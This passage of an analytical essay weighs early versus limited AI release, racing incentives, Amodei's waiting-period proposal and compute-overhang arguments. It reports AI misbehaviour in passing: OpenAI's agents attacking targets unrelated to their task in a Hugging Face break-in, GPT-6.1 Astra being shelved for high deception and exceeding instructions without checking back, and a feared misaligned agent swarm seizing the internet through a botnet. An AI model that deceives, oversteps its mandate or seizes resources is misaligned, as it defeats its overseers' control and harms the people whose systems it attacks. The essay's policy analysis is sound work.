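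She also thought that even a short delay was valuable, because one more year gives eight billion people a year each, and they need to use only a tiny part of that time well. She added that relations between rival countries can improve, and that public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. Some current proposals call for much longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

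### Must a careful company race?

The most common excuse for speed is that a less careful rival will win otherwise. Grace tested it with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. On average, the first player gets:

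| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player holds back | −10 | 0 |

The best move is to copy the other player. If both are holding back, neither gains by starting.

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. But Grace acknowledged that a loss of ten units is far too small to represent human extinction. If the loss is a thousand units, the 45% threshold falls to about 1%, while the 90% threshold stays the same. A player who trusts the other to hold back should then hold back too unless the risk is tiny, but a player who is sure the other will build should usually build too.

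Developers' beliefs about one another matter a great deal, and a surprise product launch gives rivals good reason to think they are in a race. Early release has this drawback even if the product itself is harmless.

In a more detailed model, Grace let the players divide their effort between capabilities and safety, with half the benefit of one player's safety work passing to the other. In one example, where the rival raced at full speed and unaligned AI had a 7% chance of causing doom, the first player still did best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning. Grace warned that her models were probably not very good and that the answer changed with the assumptions. She used them to show that racing was not obviously right, and said she was undecided about whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea.

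A related worry is that a developer that never releases a product will lose influence. It earns less, so it may be unable to afford frontier models, and other companies will set the industry's norms. Grace was skeptical of working on dangerous AI to gain a say in how it is developed. She argued that if nobody can control a system, the good intentions of the person who switches it on matter little. But she admitted that she would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

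Early in its history, Anthropic let a competitor release first and still became one of the leading developers, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to release first to stay competitive. Not every developer can wait for another to go first, but critics of early release would accept a period in which nobody released.

### The charge of motivated reasoning

Alexander opened his essay by imagining a statement in which the oil company ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling in the meantime. A reader might wonder whether the company is lying. Even if it is sincere, its income might bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never comes.

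Alexander had the same worry about OpenAI, which planned to behave like a normal AI company now and a very careful one later. The plan was convenient, because a company that cared only about profit would want to do the first part anyway. He found OpenAI more believable than his imaginary ExxonMobil, since there were real arguments for changing course later. He also relayed a harsher theory from the writer Brian Chau, that warnings about dangerous AI are a form of advertising, because a company that says its product might take over the world implies that the product is very impressive.

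Advocates' financial interests do not refute the case for early release. Whether unused computing power makes a sudden jump in capabilities more likely does not depend on who profits from the claim. Christiano made a large part of the case after he had left OpenAI. People also have motives other than profit. Grace suggested that some resist slowing AI because they hope to live long enough to enjoy its benefits, find the research fascinating, or dislike obstructing other people's projects. Critics can have interests too, particularly if they work for a competitor.

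A company's motives matter most when outsiders have to take its word. Outsiders can examine an argument about overhangs themselves, but they cannot easily check a company's claim that a model is safe enough to sell or that it is too early to slow down. Altman's promise to change course depended on judgements of that kind.

The way to separate sincerity from convenience is to look at cases where safety and profit point in different directions. *Decoding Intentions* offers a useful idea here, the costly signal: a statement or action for which a company or government pays a price if it fails to follow through. The price may be political or reputational as well as financial. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds the question of how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it implies. An essay about caution is very easy to fake. These would be harder:

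- Stating in advance exactly what would make the company slow down, and letting outsiders judge when that point has come. Alexander noted that OpenAI's charter, with its promise to help a rival close to AGI, did not settle who would decide what counted as close.
- Delaying a launch when the company's own forecasters say that this would reduce racing.
- Using what one release teaches to hold back the next. Mowshowitz broadly supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, but thought it could be great only if developers used it partly "to figure out when to stop".

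OpenAI's record on this test is mixed. It spent six months making GPT-4 safer, a real sacrifice, but then launched it when its forecasters favored a longer wait. Toner later said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. If so, the nonprofit board that Altman presented as a check on commercial pressure had no chance to act as one before the launch. In September 2026, as Altman joined the calls for a slowdown, OpenAI planned to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Delaying a listing costs more than making a statement, but companies also do it for ordinary financial reasons.

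*Decoding Intentions* caused a dispute at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that after it came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Neither account is evidence about whether ChatGPT sped up AI.

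Anthropic should face the same test. Its delay of Claude counts in its favor, as does its decision in April 2026, described in *The Deferral Trap*, not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. But *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and had removed it by the time it was worth $380 billion. The blog post does not claim that the rising valuation caused the change, and the dates alone could not prove it. The removal does show that a public commitment is a weak restraint if the company can cancel it.

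## The case for limited release and a slower pace

Someone can agree that developers learn from the use of their models and still think developers release them too freely or too fast. On this view, a developer should decide separately who gets a new model, when they get it, and how soon a stronger one follows. Limited release covers the first two decisions. A developer might give the model to its own staff, then to a few hundred outside testers, and only later to the public. The third decision is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. For example, the developer might put off training the next model until it has fixed the faults that users found in the current one.

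### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a cautious release more than three years before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text predictor trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It published the weights of a small version first, then released larger versions over the next nine months.

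| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the published version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to gather evidence. It shared larger versions with outside researchers before publishing them, and a group at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model averaged 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model. It said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

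The release was gradual, but OpenAI could not take back any stage because it had published the weights. The delay also depended on nobody else releasing a similar model. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full-size model while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed OpenAI's later claim that its caution had come from expecting AGI to arrive in one leap. He said that the release had not depended on that expectation at all, and that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each step. He conceded that publishing the full model at once would probably have been fine, but said nobody could have been sure of that in February 2019. He also feared that OpenAI was starting to dismiss concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, an attitude he considered very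 dangerous for more advanced systems.

Brundage seems to me right about the history. Altman's later remark that the episode led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment fits Brundage's account better than OpenAI's. If Brundage is right, staged release was an early and more careful form of iterative deployment, and the dispute is over how long each stage should last and what evidence would justify ending it.

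### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it at the time. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it had used the model for safety research instead, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Companies including Notion and Quora tested Claude privately for some months before its public launch on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's.

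By not launching in the middle of 2022, Anthropic gave up the chance to win the first mass audience for a chatbot, which went to OpenAI. The benefit is less clear. If a launch then would have set off the same race that ChatGPT did, Anthropic delayed that race by about half a year, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was able to study a capable assistant in the meantime, but a company acting alone can't stop a competitor from starting a race.

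### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

By 2026 Anthropic was at the front of that race and asking for ways to slow it. In June it urged developers to agree on a verifiable way to slow or pause in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In September its chief executive said the slowdown should begin.

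In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

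He did not concede that the people who called for a pause in 2023 had been right, and asked what they would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so he considered them an almost endless source of insight. In his view, spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

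Amodei's view is close to that of Christiano, who also expected most useful safety work to come once researchers had more dangerous systems to study. The alignment researchers whom Scott Alexander consulted in 2023 would disagree, since they said they already had plenty to work on. The bacteria comparison also applies only to alignment research. Legislators could have used another year in 2023 regardless of how much researchers could learn from the models of the time, and Amodei himself lists public deliberation as one use of extra time now.

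His argument also conflicts somewhat with the decision to hold back Claude. If extra time was worth little to alignment researchers in 2022, delaying the race by half a year gained them little. The decision makes more sense as an attempt to avoid drawing in more competitors, since a small group could more easily slow down together later.

### Leading and accelerating

According to Amodei, a company that wants everyone to slow down still has a reason to stay at the front, because a successful company makes careful practices attractive to its rivals. He calls this a race to the top and gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

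In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) acknowledged a drawback of the race to the top. He wrote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not leading and better for one that is, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall and said the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

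That last admission weakens the case for leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so encourages others to do both. If even Anthropic's standard of safety is woefully inadequate, as he believes, raising rivals to that standard does too little to justify the acceleration.

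One of Anthropic's defenders on the forum LessWrong argued against stopping alone with a hypothetical example. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when some other company does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The example assumes that the 60% would be the same whether or not Anthropic had been pushing its rivals to move faster, which is the point in dispute.

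### A waiting period for new models

In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. His most novel proposal was a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

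The wait is meant to slow progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose that each new model halves the time needed to build the next, so that the gaps between models shrink from six months to three and then to six weeks. With a 90-day wait, researchers would have to keep working with the previous model for the first 90 days after each new one. That would take up half of a six-month gap, but it would last longer than an entire six-week gap.

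The rule limits one use of a model but does not forbid selling it. In principle, a company could sell a model to the public before letting it work on a successor. People who worry about secret development fear the opposite order.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself, a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the pressure that investors and competition put on the company. Amodei said the wait might grow. Anthropic had also taken several other steps:

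- It put pretraining of its next model back from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then.
- It put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
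- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. The company used part of the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff transfers may matter more than the dates because they shift effort from capabilities to safety indefinitely.

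Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any slowdown. Anthropic has already begun working with some.

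*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market next opened after the company announced the delay. This suggests that a company can announce a delay of this size without frightening its shareholders, though one morning's trading is little evidence of the long-run cost of going slower.

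### OpenAI's cancelled launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

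OpenAI skipped one model in its series, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept releasing others. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). People expected the cancelled model to be much better at working without human help, which would have made its willingness to exceed instructions more dangerous.

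This is at most part of the change of plan that Altman promised in 2023. It shows that OpenAI will cancel a planned launch and withhold a finished model when it dislikes the test results. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the outcome itself. The 2023 promise also covered the danger that releases would accelerate an unsafe race, and cancelling a faulty model doesn't reduce that danger unless training slows too.

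Some evidence suggests that training did slow. OpenAI dated its pause in training to September, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had already reported one in August, along with a shift of resources to safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman also told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was running short of computing power, but outsiders can mistake that kind of restriction for caution.

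### Altman's call for limits

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They said every frontier developer should make the same commitment. They wanted limits that would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

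The new proposal comes closer than the 2023 essay to stating when OpenAI would stop. The essay's promise set no threshold and named no one to judge whether OpenAI had to stop. The new proposal includes a scale, perplexity, on which someone could set a threshold, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a week earlier. It still names no judge, and as Constantin observed, OpenAI did not say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

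Despite their rivalry, Altman and Amodei now both want to keep building, reject slowing down alone for long, and want rules that bind their competitors. They differ on what to restrain. A waiting period slows the process by which models improve their successors, while OpenAI's limits would cap the capability that process may reach, so a developer could obey either rule while breaking the other.

### Objections from those who want a pause

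The AI Futures Project, which had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, considered Amodei's November plan a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

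The six-week delay in pretraining had the smallest estimated effect of all the measures. It would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay and still make much of the same progress.

Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was considering how much a delay hurts a company's competitive position, while Lifland was considering how much it postpones dangerous AI. If both are roughly correct, a company that delays alone loses a lot of ground to its competitors and adds little time, which is a strong reason to prefer rules for everyone.

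All of these estimates are highly uncertain, as Lifland says, but even the largest falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. A regulator might lengthen the wait, and so could Amodei's other measures.

The deeper disagreement is about China. Lifland thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thought it would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while governments negotiate. If talks fail and China is determined to race, he thinks American developers should resume, but go only as fast as they must to avoid losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to give up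 the benefits of AI, and believes that careful developers can make it safe.

Amodei's own figures give Lifland some support. He estimated that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if American companies could use all of that lead for safety, they would gain at most a year, the bottom of the range he wanted. He would lengthen the lead with export controls on chips. In September he also proposed coordination with China, but the November essay says little about it.

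Lifland also doubted that regulators should rely mainly on blocking models that reach a capability threshold without safeguards to match, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgements. He still wanted governments to have this power, since companies are worse placed to judge their own activities in the public interest, but he preferred to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's thresholds, because somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

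### What slower release could cost

Other critics think even modest restraint may do harm. Amodei himself takes the loss of benefits seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die for each year of delay. People would keep the models they already have, so the loss would come from having to wait longer for the benefits of the next ones. Whether that loss outweighs a lower risk of catastrophe depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

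A more immediate problem is that slower release also delays defensive tools. Altman and Brockman cite defense against cyberattacks as one reason to keep building smarter AI. A developer can ease this problem by giving a model first to the people who maintain important software. But someone has to choose those people, and any small organizations they overlook stay exposed.

Limited release also concentrates power. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choices and helps prevent such concentration, and a costly safety regime might benefit a few rich companies. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Such a motive would not make the rules wrong, but it is a good reason to have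 someone other than the leading companies write them and to check how they would affect smaller competitors.

Limited release may also leave the public less aware of what AI can do. Outsiders know of GPT-6.1 Astra's deception mainly from the company's statements and press reports, because they could not test the model themselves. If developers keep their strongest models private for long, legislators and independent researchers will base their decisions on weaker ones. Embedded evaluators would help if they are allowed to tell the public what they find.

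This gap could grow even under Anthropic's current rules. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models, with no stated end, but its waiting period for research use lasts only 14 days. A model could therefore spend months helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company could use it.

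## Whether early release reduces overhang and gives more time later

Supporters of early release propose a trade. They accept less time now, while AI is fairly harmless, and expect to gain time later, when it is close to dangerous. The gain is meant to come from using up an overhang before it can feed a sudden jump. People in this debate seldom say which overhang they mean, and the word covers at least four different stocks:

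- Unused hardware: chips, and factories able to make them, that nobody has yet turned to training or running the most capable models.
- Unspent capital: money that investors would put into AI if they thought it worth the risk.
- Undiscovered methods: improvements in training or design that researchers could find fairly easily but have not found.
- Unnoticed abilities: things existing models can already do that nobody has tried or put to use.

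Selling a weak model affects each of these differently.

### Hardware and money

The world had a large stock of unused hardware in 2022. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which language models also need. By 2026, little suitable hardware was idle. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, the research group Epoch AI thought a shortage was likely near, particularly for AI agents that work through long tasks.

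Products helped use up that stock, but they also pay for a bigger one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Early release has left the world with far more chips than it would otherwise have, and nearly all of them are in use.

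Keeping chips in use prevents a sudden jump only if they stay on the same work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's computing power, with 64% going to research on stronger models, 19% to customers and 7% idle. If that company moved its customers' entire share to this research, the research would have about 30% more computing power. Larsen and Dean want companies to do the opposite, and in their second example customers get 51% and research on stronger models gets 19%. They estimate that capping such research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

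So customers can slow research by occupying chips. But a company in the second example could cut its customers off and give research almost four times as much computing power within days. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their chips. Without some check of that kind, a large fleet of commercial chips is itself an overhang.

Similarly, a successful product leaves less room for a later jump in spending, as Christiano argued, but it does so by bringing the spending forward, which is what critics object to.

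Unspent money is also less of a risk than it sounds, because turning it into working computers takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result. Simple extrapolation put the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips at around 2030, and allowing for these delays moved it to around 2035. If construction delays already rule out a sudden jump in spending, early release is not needed to prevent one.

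### Methods and abilities

Selling a model helps researchers find better training methods only indirectly. The revenue funds their work, and customers' requests can help them decide what to study, as happened with InstructGPT. But researchers cannot find every method in advance, because some improvements work, or are worth using, only in larger models.

Progress since ChatGPT has not been especially even. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of benchmarks has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A new method therefore sped up the whole field about a year and a half after ChatGPT's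 release. Supporters of early release can reply that without early products, the same method would have arrived later and caused a bigger jump. Nobody can check that, but early release clearly left new methods still to be found.

The case for release is strongest for unnoticed abilities, because millions of users try things that test designers would not think of. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says the company was "shocked" by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and how creatively they used it. Building products can also bring out abilities that a model already has. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) recalls arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling in late 2025 more because of changes to Claude Code, the software it worked through, than because of the model itself.

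Testing with larger budgets can reveal some of the capabilities that early release would reveal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could finish the exercise until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Testers with a smaller budget would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. They could correct that mistake by raising the token budget, without releasing the models.

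In January 2026 OpenAI began to use "capability overhang" in a more commercial sense. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the term as the gap between what AI tools can do and the use ordinary customers make of them. OpenAI measured this gap by counting the reasoning tokens its models generated for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as much. Even among active users of ChatGPT's plan for large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis and 12% had never used search.

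Much of this gap has little to do with a sudden jump. If a subscriber asks ChatGPT only for recipes, other people already know about the abilities that the subscriber ignores, so this narrow use doesn't hide a dangerous ability from the world. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought OpenAI talked about a gap to avoid admitting that it lacked clear product-market fit.

OpenAI also reported that, after three years of releases, the gap was widening. Thompson's explanation is that models are improving faster than people learn to use them. He rejects the pacing movement's philosophy, but if he is right about the cause, slowing the next model would reduce this overhang more reliably than releasing it early.

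### The search for precedents

The hardware version of the argument rests on a general prediction: if a technology stands still while its main input keeps improving, it will leap forward once the obstacle goes. Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases of this in December 2023, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

He imagined a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, after which better chips would let developers quickly return to the old trend. Another technology counted as a precedent only if its progress had paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then been unusually fast because its inputs had improved.

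Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress, most of them from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He also thought about technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. His answer to the question in the title was "No." These were the nearest cases:

- Land speed records came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, and during the Second World War engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite get back to the pre-war trend, and then progress paused again.
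- Optical cables and particle accelerators both went through slow periods followed by rapid ones, and the cables fully caught up with their old trend. But technical difficulties had caused the slow periods. One new generation of cable needed three design changes at once.
- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries went on producing it. Heninger found no usable figures on costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.
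- Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules drove costs up. People who want to relax those rules hope to cut costs by a factor of ten. If the old trend had merely been waiting to resume, they should expect a factor of a million.

After publication, a reader suggested looking at the naval treaties between the world wars. Heninger found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, and maybe for Italy's, but not for any other great power. A naval specialist then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, and off by about a factor of ten at some points. Heninger also doubted that he could have learned much from reliable figures, because countries build warships mainly in response to the international situation.

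He offered some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When American scientists ended a temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back. AI companies also buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly if AI development stopped, whereas builders of record-breaking cars never bought enough jet engines to affect how fast engines improved.

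Heninger still considered a hardware overhang plausible and bad, but not the most likely result of a pause. His evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion. One partial match in several hundred graphs suggests that such leaps are rare, but long outside interruptions to a valuable technology are also rare, so such leaps have had few chances to occur.

### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

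The natural objection to Heninger is that AI depends on computing, an unusual input that has been getting cheaper for decades and might keep doing so even if AI research stood still. One forum commenter calculated the possible effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. If better methods supplied another factor of 64, and a developer were willing to spend eight times as much, its next training run could be effectively about 32,000 times larger.

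This estimate is much too high. Nvidia has released those cards about two years apart, so by the commenter's own figures, three years would bring an eightfold gain, not 64-fold. The rest of the estimate depends on researchers and investors carrying on almost as though there were no pause.

The commenter was responding to a 2024 essay that denied this. The essay argued that if AI companies could not do large training runs, they would want less of everything those runs require. Chipmakers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Since many of these inputs depend on one another in sequence, developers could not catch up all at once.

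The essay's most useful point is that the effect of a pause depends on how quickly developers could use up the overhang afterward. Suppose that without a pause the takeoff would last two years. The pause shortens that time for safety researchers only if developers can use up the accumulated hardware in much less than two years, perhaps in a few months. If ordering chips, building data centers and learning to train bigger models would take two years anyway, researchers still get the full two years after the pause. They may also gain a great deal from the pause itself, since AI might otherwise have become dangerous during that period.

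Critics answered that Nvidia also sells to gamers, and that companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already had. This is a good answer if a pause stops only the largest training runs, but it creates a problem for supporters of early release. Demand for existing products would keep chips improving during the pause, so the more people use AI products, the more hardware would accumulate while those runs are stopped. Altman's 2023 plan was to sell products now and slow down later, but by this reasoning the sales make the slowdown more likely to end in a jump in capabilities.

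In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a pause would lead to a burst of progress only if someone suddenly reversed or evaded the limit on training and developers could then catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. If developers resumed at the old rate, a two-year pause would just delay progress by two years.

Stein-Perlman took an intermediate view. He doubted that developers could fully catch up, partly because they learn from each training run. A company would get more out of an enormous run if it had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI products also bring in money, talented staff and user data, which speed up progress and would be scarcer during a pause.

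His conditions suggest how to slow AI without building up an overhang. A limit that rises gradually never releases a burst of progress, whereas one that expires on a fixed date might. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly distinguishes choosing how fast to go from halting AI and resuming later in a worse position, which he considers a blunder.

Stein-Perlman also distinguished between stopping training and stopping deployment. If a company keeps training models but does not sell them, its chips stay in use and it keeps learning how to build stronger models. Safety researchers can still get most of the benefit if the company shares the models with them. Preparing society mostly requires wide use, though frightening demonstrations can achieve part of it. So the risk of a hardware overhang is a reason not to stop training suddenly, but it has little bearing on whether to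 sell a model once it exists.

### When all the hardware is already in use

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that racing to avoid an overhang would be suicidal. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, published on the book's website, they argue that even if the smartest AI needed a large share of the world's computers, this would not keep progress slow.

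They expect intelligence to have thresholds. Human intelligence developed gradually from something like a chimpanzee's, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed all the world's data centers to run might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards the same hardware could run a thousand AIs cleverer than people. A modern data center uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has plenty of room to become more efficient.

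The light bulb comparison shows that there is room for improvement, but not whether an AI would take days or decades to find it. The evolutionary example doesn't help much either, since "fast" there means millions of years.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers need far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it, so finishing a training run frees a great deal of hardware. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies at once. The reader added that making a model three times larger multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so the number of possible copies grows with each generation.

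Customers do make some difference here. If a company has promised the freed chips to paying users, it has to break that promise before it can run 1,250 copies on research. But moving faster can't remove this overhang, because each training run creates it again.

Yudkowsky and Soares's last objection is that growing smarter AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to make AIs that care about what their designers want. Supporters of early release disagree, since they expect to learn alignment from the models themselves. This disagreement is not about hardware, so a person could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about chips and still hope to learn a lot from weak models.

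### Buying chips while warning of an overhang

*Planning for AGI and beyond* gave "less of a compute overhang" as a reason to prefer AGI soon. A year later, in February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the production of AI chips. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion would have been about 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argues that anyone who thinks AGI should come while computing power is scarce should not try to make computing power abundant, because extra chips would both bring AGI closer and make the takeoff faster. It predicts that Altman will never raise $7 trillion, but notes that even 1% of that would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Altman publicly explained the plan by saying that AI infrastructure is crucial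 to economic competitiveness, without mentioning overhangs, according to the statement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*.

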